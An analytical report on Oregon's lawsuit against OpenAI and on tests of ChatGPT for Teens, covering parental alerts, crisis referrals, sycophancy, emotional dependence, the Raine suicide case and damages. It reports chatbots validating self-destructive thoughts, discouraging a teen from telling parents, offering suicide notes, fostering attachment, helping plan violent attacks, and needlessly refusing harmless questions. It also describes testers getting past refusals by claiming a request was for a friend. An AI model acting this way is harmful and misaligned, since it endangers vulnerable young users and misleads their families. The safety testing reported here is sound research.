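According to AiNews' *OpenAI balances teen safety privacy and age prediction in AI*, OpenAI put teenagers' safety first where it conflicts with privacy or freedom. A two-week wait is hard to reconcile with that priority when a user has plainly said that they are 13. OpenAI could apply the teen settings to those accounts immediately and ask only their owners for proof of age. It would still mistake some adults for teenagers, because adults write fiction, make jokes and let children use their accounts. But far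 fewer adults would have to identify themselves than if OpenAI checked everyone.

How much privacy families give up also depends on what OpenAI does with the data. In early August 2026, OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed "Off" as the default for using a linked teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. By late November the default was "On". The institute also found that OpenAI could use teenagers' chats for training unless they or a parent opted out.

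### What the teen version blocks

ChatGPT for Teens runs inside the ordinary ChatGPT app, where OpenAI switches on settings, instructions, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as self-harm or violence). The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default.

Some of these limits held up well. ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food or advice on hiding self-harm. The Oregon Department of Justice accuses ChatGPT of giving children instructions for suicide and writing suicide notes. In 2025, researchers got ChatGPT to write three suicide notes for a fake 13-year-old's profile, according to CBS News. The 2026 tests give less support to the accusation as it applies to the teen version.

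The launch coverage could still mislead a parent. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) suggests in its headline that the chatbot avoids both subjects, but the testers had long conversations with it about suicide. The quality of the responses matters more than whether the subject comes up, because a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all could leave a teenager in danger without advice.

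ChatGPT was less consistent in refusing violent roleplay. OpenAI's rules forbid first-person violent roleplay with minors, even if it is not graphic, but ChatGPT sometimes said it would not play such a scene and then did so in the next sentence. The filter for romantic roleplay also missed indirect versions. For example, when asked whether it was cheating on the user, ChatGPT answered as a partner would.

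OpenAI had also promised less emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Before and after the launch, the testers sent 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The replies barely changed. ChatGPT still claimed to have tastes and interests. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It turned down a tester who confessed to a crush on it, but offered to keep chatting in a friendly way.

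Robbie Torney of Common Sense told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would take three promises from the launch: ChatGPT would alert them if their child was in trouble, would not act like a friend, and would help with learning instead of just doing homework. Torney said the new version behaved much like the old one on all three.

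OpenAI introduced break reminders to encourage healthier use, but testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts split among different chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new ones could spend an evening on ChatGPT without seeing a reminder.

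### The linked account

OpenAI introduced linked accounts for parents and teenagers in September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the alerts about the teenager's safety stop.

A teenager without a linked parent still gets the teen version's content limits, but not the alerts or the controls that a parent can set. When the teen version launched, Common Sense Media wrote that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. That is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT's controls help most families, but Common Sense Media was drawing particularly on experience with social media, not on measurements of ChatGPT.

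Parents who link accounts get some controls that work better than others. Quiet Hours, which blocks ChatGPT at times a parent chooses, worked in the tests unless the teenager changed the time zone on their device. Study Hours is much weaker. It starts new chats in Study mode, which guides a student through a problem with hints and questions, but a teenager can return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting the "@study" tag at the start of a message. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

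OpenAI told Axios that it intended Study Hours to be flexible, after consulting teenagers and education experts. A parent might expect a lock, but OpenAI's help page accurately describes the feature as a choice of how new chats begin. The institute's complaint on this point is about OpenAI's design.

### Alerts to parents

Before September 2025, OpenAI had no system for telling parents about a worrying conversation. OpenAI set out its plans for alerts in *Building towards age prediction*, saying that it might involve law enforcement in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. The alerts first covered self-harm, suicide, and accounts that OpenAI had closed over conversations about violence. The eating-disorder alerts that OpenAI announced with the teen version did not start until 10 September 2026.

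The institute tested the alerts to parents in two ways, so two reports of the results that seem to conflict are compatible. OPB reports Oregon's allegation that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Megaw reports that testers did receive alerts on some accounts.

For the first test, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They posed as four invented teenagers, aged 13 to 17, and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in every conversation. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, but no alerts arrived within that time or later.

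The other evidence comes from the general mental health tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account for a 13-year-old. The psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource, from an account for another 13-year-old. Two alerts arrived again, each within an hour of the testing on the subject it concerned.

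OPB's wording is therefore accurate for the new accounts but too broad for the teen version as a whole. The two alerts in 541 prompts are also not a detection rate, because many of the prompts concerned conditions that the alerts do not cover, and one alert may be enough for a series of messages about the same danger.

The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single disclosure is. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that alerts are not available immediately on newly linked accounts. It told the institute that the delay lasts about three hours, and it told reporters that much of the testing had ended before then. OpenAI did not mention the delay on its help page in early August, but by late November the page included a warning that alerts might take "up to a few hours" to become available.

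The delay probably explains some of the missing alerts. It cannot explain all of them if the institute's records are right, because some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. The institute did not say how many. One or two might be accidents, but ten would be strong evidence of another problem. Tests before 10 September also could not have produced alerts about eating disorders.

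The institute's own explanation is no better established. The accounts that produced alerts differed from those that didn't in more than their history, because at least some of them were paid, while all the new accounts were free. The first alert after the launch came on 28 August, only three days into the second round of tests, so that account did not have weeks of history unless testers had been using it earlier.

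A better experiment would link a set of new accounts, wait a full day and then have each disclose the same crisis. Half the accounts would have months of ordinary homework questions in their history, and the other half would have previous conversations about self-harm. If both groups triggered alerts equally often, the history theory would be wrong. OpenAI could also check its own logs to see whether its system missed the original conversations, whether human reviewers rejected them or whether the alerts were not yet active.

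The failure is less serious if it comes from a delay after linking accounts, because a family would go without alerts only once, for a few hours. If the system needs a history of distress before it sends an alert, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year could disclose a crisis for the first time and their parents might not be alerted.

OpenAI has a reason not to alert parents to every suspicious message, because most of the alerts could be false. It estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 150 of every 100,000, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A filter that caught all 150 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly seven of every eight flags would be wrong. Some false alarms could do harm, for example by exposing a private conversation to an abusive parent. Human review reduces false alarms but takes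 time.

That trade-off is a weaker excuse for missing the test conversations, which were explicit from the first few exchanges. The institute says some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Those apps have far fewer users, who come for mental health support, so the apps do not have to find rare crises among millions of ordinary chats.

The alerts that did arrive gave parents little useful information. They did not include the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not send another when the testers continued to discuss the same dangers. In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were on.

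### Crisis referrals

If no alert reaches a parent, the teenager depends on what ChatGPT tells them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, and that it would send sensitive chats to safer versions of its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The institute tested ChatGPT's responses by sending the same 201 crisis prompts before and after the teen version launched, from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

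| What the response included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| A named crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

A single response can count in several rows. Overall, ChatGPT became more likely to direct teenagers to a trusted adult and less likely to name a hotline or tell them to act immediately.

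The results varied widely by subject. For suicide and self-harm, 88 percent of responses offered some resource both before and after the launch, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent. That share fell from 63 to 3 percent for depression and rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use. ChatGPT never named a hotline in response to the eating-disorder prompts, though it offered other resources more often after the launch.

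The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger, refused to help conceal the behaviour and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a doctor. But ChatGPT had almost stopped asking questions that could reveal how urgent a situation was. The share of responses to crisis prompts that contained a question fell from virtually all before the launch to 13 percent afterwards. The replies also became harder to read, with the reading level on the matched prompts rising from about eighth grade to tenth grade.

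For each of the gravest dangers it tests, the institute wanted at least 95 percent of the responses that warranted a resource to include one. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. It had fallen equally short on suicide and self-harm before the teen version launched, so the teen version neither caused nor fixed that problem.

### What the 26 percent means

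According to Megaw, Oregon cites the finding that ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in about a quarter of the tests. The share was 26 percent of 201 prompts, or about 52. If the prompts were a random sample of all similar messages, the 95 percent margin of error would be about six percentage points, giving a range of 20 to 32 percent.

By the same reasoning, the fall from 77 to 74 percent is too small to distinguish from chance. The ten-point fall in how often ChatGPT named a hotline is less likely to be chance, but a change to the underlying model could have caused it.

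The institute chose the prompts to cover a range of conditions rather than randomly sampling what teenagers write, so the overall figure depends on how many prompts it included for each condition. For the suicide and self-harm prompts alone, the share without a resource was 12 percent. Teenagers may raise these subjects in different proportions and often less directly. The six-point margin of error accounts only for chance variation, not for these differences.

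The scoring also treats each response separately. A teenager who received a hotline number in one response still has it when the next response leaves it out, so the share of whole conversations without any resource could be lower than 26 percent. It could also be higher, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The tests do not show which effect is larger.

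At least 40 of the 52 responses without a crisis resource must still have encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult, because 94 percent of all the responses did and only about 12 did not. That would be good advice for many teenagers, but it is a poor substitute for a hotline if the teenager lives with an abusive father, as one of the testers' characters did.

OpenAI disputes the institute's finding on crisis referrals. It told Axios that its larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources it displayed to users under 18 during the test period. Fried gives no figures. If OpenAI was counting displays, the number could have risen because more teenagers were using ChatGPT or discussing a crisis, even if each was less likely to see a hotline. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would need to show how often a hotline appeared in the conversations that called for one.

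## Whether ChatGPT harms teenagers

Oregon alleges that children were harmed by ChatGPT's dangerous answers about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide, and by emotional dependence on the chatbot. An inadequate answer, such as one that leaves out a hotline number, does not necessarily lead to harm. In announcing the suit, the Oregon Department of Justice also linked ChatGPT to violence by children against other people.

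Each of these harms needs its own evidence. A teenager could act on a dangerous answer the same evening, while dependence would build over months and might not involve a dangerous answer. The victims of violence may never have used ChatGPT.

### Dangerous answers in the 2025 tests

The department's announcement mentions "multiple studies" without naming them. Its reference to suicide notes matches a 2025 investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, but press accounts of the complaint do not confirm that Oregon cites that investigation.

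For CCDH's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers entered 20 prepared prompts from each account. They then sent all 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, the interface developers use to access a model directly. They classified 638 of the 1,200 API responses, or 53 percent, as harmful. Of those, 297 included follow-up suggestions, some of which encouraged the user to explore the harmful subject further.

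CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave researchers the first dangerous advice within two minutes and a suicide plan within 65 minutes. When it refused a request, the researchers could often get the answer by saying it was for a friend or a presentation. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. The review found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity before giving a detailed plan for it, and that it frequently gave out a crisis hotline.

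The 53 percent describes responses to prompts that CCDH wrote to test the limits of the safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong. The 1,200 responses also came from only 60 prompts, which makes them much weaker evidence about other questions than responses to 1,200 different prompts would be. The API also lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the two.

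CCDH later compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with its successor, GPT-5. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. CCDH's chief executive called the new model an upgrade that produced even more potential harm. The test was too small to establish that, because two equally risky models would show a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time by chance. But the result doesn't suggest that GPT-5 was safer at its launch either.

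OpenAI replied that CCDH had not tested the improvements the company made in early October 2025. That month, OpenAI published its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5.

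OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the remaining 9 percent is not an error rate for ordinary use. OpenAI also wrote the standards for judging the answers. Even the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether an answer was desirable, so CCDH and OpenAI could grade the same answer differently.

### What newer chatbots miss

The 2025 results are out of date because OpenAI has replaced both GPT-4o and the first GPT-5. In Common Sense's 2026 tests, ChatGPT's teen version generally withheld methods of self-harm. Recent research suggests that the more persistent problem is failing to recognise danger when a teenager does not state it openly.

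Older models already had this weakness. In 2025, McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots, including ChatGPT running on GPT-4o mini, 30 suicide-related questions 100 times each. The chatbots declined to answer the questions that experts considered most dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, always answered the least dangerous ones. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of this and similar studies, found that chatbots handled the most and least dangerous questions adequately but failed systematically on those in between.

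*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer and older chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing or declining to tell a parent. Because the copies were identical up to that point, any later difference in the chatbot's behaviour would come from that reply or from chance.

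The researchers ran the conversations with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should focus on safety. Across 22 safety criteria, the chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the time without the instruction and 24.9 percent with it. But the failure rate stayed at 52 percent for indirect signs of suicide risk and close to 75 percent for responding properly to self-harm.

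A chatbot could fail by missing a warning sign, responding too late or not asking a necessary question, so those figures do not mean that the chatbots gave instructions for self-harm in three-quarters of the conversations. The averages cover chatbots from several companies, which the researchers reached through APIs, and another language model did the grading. They show a common weakness in the technology but are not a failure rate for ChatGPT for Teens.

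The benefit of the instruction is relevant to Oregon's complaint about age prediction, because a company can give its chatbot such an instruction only if it knows or guesses that the user is a teenager. A 13-year-old whom OpenAI treats as an adult may not get the better responses that the model can already give.

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the published research. Newer chatbots responded much better than older ones to direct statements about suicide, but they still struggled when a simulated teenager spread warning signs over several messages. In one study, a fictional girl said she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30 percent of the chatbots supported the idea. The reviewers found no study of how chatbots had responded to real young people in distress.

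### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, is dangerous when someone says that nobody would miss them, though it can be harmless when someone asks for an opinion on a poem.

Training on approval can produce this habit even if no one at the company intends it. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better, or they collect users' thumbs-up ratings. A second program, called a reward model, learns from this feedback to predict which replies people will like. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores higher.

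Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will score agreeable replies slightly higher. Because the chatbot's training favours whichever reply scores higher, the chatbot may end up agreeing in nearly every case, not just in 60 percent of them.

Developers can counteract this by rewarding other qualities. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to distressed users and used its standards to train GPT-5. This approach has a commercial cost, however, because a chatbot that disagrees more may be less popular, as O'Brien and Ortutay note.

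An older experiment suggests how sycophancy could affect a conversation about suicide. Researchers gave chatbots 24 hypothetical scenarios and asked them to rate possible replies to a suicidal person. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, the chatbots rated the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Zuromski and colleagues explain that the chatbots particularly overrated replies that sounded warm, even when the experts thought they were clinically wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, still scored about as well as counsellors with master's degrees.

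The eight states that sued in October 2026 treat sycophancy as evidence of a motive. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. Sycophancy alone cannot prove that motive, since ordinary training can produce it by accident. Internal evidence that OpenAI kept a sycophantic model because people used it more would be much stronger.

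### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that it displaces other relationships or harms the person's well-being. OpenAI similarly looks for "exclusive attachment" at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. A teenager can therefore talk to ChatGPT every day without being dependent on it.

Surveys show that the conditions for dependence are common. According to CCDH, Common Sense Media found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions and 52 percent used them at least a few times a month. Common Sense also found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. But surveys of use don't measure dependence, because they can group a teenager who tried a companion out of curiosity with one who has stopped seeing friends.

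By July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called emotional over-reliance a "really common thing" among young people and said the company was trying to work out what to do about it. He described young people who felt they could not make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. Altman gave no figures, so the remark, which O'Brien and Ortutay quote, is better evidence of what OpenAI knew than of how many teenagers had the problem.

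There is still little research on teenagers' attachment to AI. Mock and colleagues cite evidence that adolescents can have attachment-like experiences with AI companions, but say it is unclear how widespread these are or what effect they have. They also cite experiments in which emotionally supportive conversations with AI changed how much people preferred AI company. These experiments come closer to causal evidence than a survey does because the experimenters control the conversation, but a change in preference does not show that people lose touch with friends.

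A link between chatbot use and loneliness would not by itself show that chatbots harm teenagers. Chatbots might make teenagers lonelier by taking time away from friends, but lonely teenagers might also turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Both could be true of the same person. Researchers could not distinguish these explanations by measuring loneliness only once. They would have to measure it before the teenagers started using the chatbot and for months afterward, or randomly assign some of them to use it less.

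In the *SAFE-Teen* simulations, the chatbots failed the criterion on emotional dependence 54 percent of the time without the teenage-user instruction and 15 percent with it. Most of this behaviour was therefore a design choice that a developer could change by adding a few sentences of instructions. But failures on dependence increased for more than 90 percent of the chatbots when the simulated teenager turned down outside help, which is when a teenager most needs the chatbot to keep directing them to other people.

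### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal planning alongside similar estimates for emotional attachment and for psychosis or mania. The table applies all three to 800 million users, an approximate figure that O'Brien and Ortutay take from a July 2025 JPMorgan Chase report.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 800 million users |
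|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

*This figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding up the last column would overstate the total. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the results substantially. The company did not give separate estimates for minors, and teenagers could be more or less likely than adults to show these signs.

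The estimates count people who brought, or seemed to bring, their distress to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Someone who was already planning suicide and asked ChatGPT for help would count in the first row even if the conversation persuaded them to call a doctor.

### Violence against others

The evidence on violence is the least developed part of Oregon's case. In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN used accounts for 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten would help. The exceptions were Snapchat's My AI and Claude, so ChatGPT was among the eight.

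This test can show that a chatbot would help someone who asked. To connect ChatGPT to an actual attack, the state would need to know what the attacker asked, what the chatbot added to their plans, and whether they would have gone ahead without it. Rayfield told OPB that ChatGPT had helped children commit acts of violence, but OPB's report does not identify a case.

CCDH's *Killer Apps* cites a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT and the company had banned the account, but it did not alert the police. Months later, the suspect allegedly killed eight people. The case raises a serious question about how OpenAI should respond to warnings, but it does not show that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, because someone who already intends violence may reveal that to a chatbot. In a separate suit over the Florida State University shooting,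 OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The death of Adam Raine

The best-documented case of alleged harm to a teenager is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork. The conversations became friendlier, and Adam began to talk about his life. His parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "confidant and therapist", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports.

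The Raines blame the chatbot's agreeableness for Adam's suicide. They say it was working as designed when it continually encouraged and validated what he said, including his most self-destructive thoughts, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. Zuromski and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same case, say the chatbot discouraged the boy from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him.

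The parents also say that OpenAI's systems recorded what the conversations were about but never stopped them. They argue that the company could have stopped them because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. If the records are as detailed as the parents say, they could show that OpenAI's software was able to detect the danger while Adam was alive. Showing that an employee knew about it would take further evidence.

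OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chat history showed the death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It added that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

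Both sides can use the 100 referrals as evidence. They support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to help, and they make it harder to portray the chatbot as steadily urging him towards death. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and let the conversations continue. ChatGPT's replies between the referrals matter more than the number of referrals.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death. A suicide can have several causes, and California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. His parents could argue that, as a vulnerable teenager, he was the kind of user who needed protection, but they would still have to persuade a jury that the conversations were a substantial factor in his death.

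By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, where the Raines had filed their suit. A central dispute in those suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). News coverage had reported no verdict on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

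Adam died before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so his case is not evidence of whether they work. A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas about existence and romanticised death. When Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

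Mathias died about six months after the GPT-5 update that OpenAI said had improved ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users. If his father's account is right, the danger was not limited to GPT-4o. But Mathias died before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, and no court has tested OpenAI's version of the conversations.

### What would establish causation

The claim that ChatGPT caused a death means that the person would probably not have died then if the chatbot had behaved differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, and the available evidence addresses the question in different ways.

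Chat logs come closest to showing whether ChatGPT harmed a particular teenager. They can show what the teenager wrote, what ChatGPT replied, and in what order. A log might show that a teenager had no plan until the chatbot supplied one, or stopped asking for help after the chatbot discouraged it. Such a sequence would be strong evidence of influence. But the log doesn't include conversations at home and at school, and the teenager may have had other reasons that they never typed.

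The number of users who have died is much weaker evidence. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. If one in ten of them had used a chatbot in their final week, and it had no effect on any of them, about 4,900 people would still have died within a week of using one. As more people use ChatGPT, more of those who die will have used it, whether or not it does any harm.

To find out whether ChatGPT affects teenagers as a population, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers with different exposure to it. They could not ethically assign anyone to a dangerous chatbot, but they could test an extra safeguard by giving it to a random half of accounts first. Suicide is rare, so even a large trial might have too few deaths to compare. Researchers could instead measure more common outcomes, such as whether distressed teenagers told an adult or saw a doctor.

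Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective study, meaning one that follows people forward in time, of how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or their use of treatment. Without such evidence, Oregon cannot reliably estimate how many deaths ChatGPT has caused, nor can OpenAI show that its product is harmless overall.

Researchers who write prompts as an invented teenager can show that a chatbot will give a particular answer under particular conditions, and others can repeat the test. The test cannot show that anyone was hurt, because no real teenager took part.

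### When chatbots help

Nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice. Some of them may get support they would not otherwise have. People in experiments have rated chatbots as more empathetic than human clinicians, and chatbots, unlike school counsellors, are available in the middle of the night.

There is better evidence for text-based help from humans. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, report that text-message crisis services reduce distress in the short term and that young people say they find them helpful. A chatbot might offer some of the same relief. But researchers have not established that the human services reduce suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot may handle the conversation less well than a person would.

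A teenager who feels better after a conversation with a chatbot may also decide that no other help is necessary and delay treatment. A referral does not always prevent this. In interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none said they had called a crisis line that the chatbot recommended, and some had found the recommendation distressing.

Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Some chatbots have refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" In one study, only 4 percent of responses to suicide-related questions contained prevention advice backed by good evidence.

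Because ChatGPT may benefit teenagers, it is harder to judge its overall effect from its worst conversations. That possible benefit is a much weaker response to a parent whose child received instructions for self-harm, since even a medicine that helps most patients can have a dangerous defect.

### Why deception may need less proof of injury

The Raines have to show that ChatGPT caused a death, but Oregon does not, because a statement to parents can be false even if no child was hurt.

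Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot will not give a 13-year-old instructions for suicide, and a researcher using an account for an invented 13-year-old asks for instructions and gets them. The test shows that the chatbot could do what the company said it would not. It proves nothing about a death, because the researcher is an adult and in no danger. Simulated prompts are therefore more useful to Oregon than they would be to the Raines.

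CCDH's 2025 results cannot show that a statement about the August 2026 teen version was false, because CCDH tested older models without that version's safeguards. To show that such a statement was false, the state needs tests of the teen version from after its launch, such as those by Common Sense.

Proof of injury matters more if Oregon's case relies on OpenAI's broad claim that ChatGPT was safe. A court might then want to know how likely children were to be harmed, as well as whether one feature failed. Proof of injury also matters for the $2.035 billion in damages, because the state says it has suffered financial harm and will have to connect that loss to what OpenAI did.

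## The money and the court orders Oregon seeks

Oregon wants OpenAI to pay at least $2.035 billion in damages, pay additional civil penalties, and make ChatGPT safer for minors. To win damages, the state has to prove a financial loss. It can collect penalties without proving a loss if OpenAI's violations were wilful, and it can get an injunction even if they were not.

### Damages, restitution and penalties

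Damages compensate a plaintiff for a loss the defendant caused, while restitution returns money or property the defendant wrongly obtained. If a company charged 1,000 parents $20 each for a safety feature that did not exist, restitution would be $20,000. If the missing feature also led each family to spend $300 on counselling, damages might cover that $300,000 total as well.

A civil penalty does not depend on either amount. A court could impose one even if the parents had paid nothing, and the money would go to the state.

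A state can also ask for disgorgement, which makes a company give up the profits from its misconduct. Oregon's demands when it sued TikTok under the same act in 2024 included disgorgement, an injunction, penalties and attorneys' fees, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum Sues TikTok for Violating Oregon Consumer Protection Laws*. Oregon has instead specified an amount of damages in its case against OpenAI, and news reports on the complaint do not mention disgorgement.

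### Where the $2.035 billion might come from

Oregon asks for at least $2.035 billion, but the court could award less or nothing. The state's rules of civil procedure require plaintiffs seeking money to state an amount in the complaint, so a precise figure does not mean Oregon already has the evidence to support it.

News reports differ on whose loss the money would cover. OPB writes that the complaint called on OpenAI to "compensate Oregonians", which suggests payments to residents. According to Megaw, the state says it has itself suffered financial harm and expects further expenses as it deals with the damage, in which case the money would go to the state. Megaw's account is more specific, and OPB may be describing a payment to Oregon's government as compensation for its people. Neither explains how the state calculated the figure or which provision entitles it to damages.

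Refunds of subscription fees are unlikely to explain the size of the claim. Even if a million Oregonians, more than the complaint says use ChatGPT, had each paid $20 a month for four years, they would have spent $960 million, less than half of what the state wants.

The minimum payment in private UTPA suits does not explain the $2.035 billion figure either. According to Public.Law's *ORS 646.638*, a person who sues successfully can recover actual damages or $200, whichever is greater. At $200 each, that sum would pay more than 10 million people, and Oregon has about 4.3 million.

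The state's own spending is a more plausible source. It could include psychiatric treatment through Medicaid, crisis services and counselling in schools. Oregon has roughly 250,000 residents aged 13 to 17, so the claim comes to about $8,000 for each of them, whether or not they have ever used ChatGPT.

States made a similar argument in the 1990s, when they sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. By then, researchers had spent decades measuring how much disease smoking caused. Oregon has no comparable research on chatbots, and it would have to separate the spending that ChatGPT caused from what it would have spent on young people's mental health anyway.

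### The legal basis for damages

The UTPA more clearly authorizes the attorney general to seek penalties and injunctions than damages for the state. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 646 — Trade Practices and Antitrust Regulation* (2023) covers injunctions, the court's remedial power, private suits and civil penalties in separate sections.

Under ORS 646.636, a court can restore money or property that people lost through an unlawful practice. This power is better suited to refunding subscribers than to covering the cost of running a crisis line.

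ORS 646.638 lets private parties recover damages. To use it, the state would have to persuade the court that it counts as a "person" under that section and that its spending was a loss of money resulting from OpenAI's conduct. The section also covers only practices forbidden by ORS 646.608, such as misrepresentation, so proving that OpenAI used an unconscionable tactic under ORS 646.607 would not be enough.

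The act leaves other legal remedies available, as the title of ORS 646.656 indicates. A state can therefore combine a UTPA claim with an older kind of claim, such as public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community. But the news reports mention only the UTPA. Unless the complaint also makes another kind of claim, the $2.035 billion is the least secure of Oregon's demands.

### Civil penalties and the number of violations

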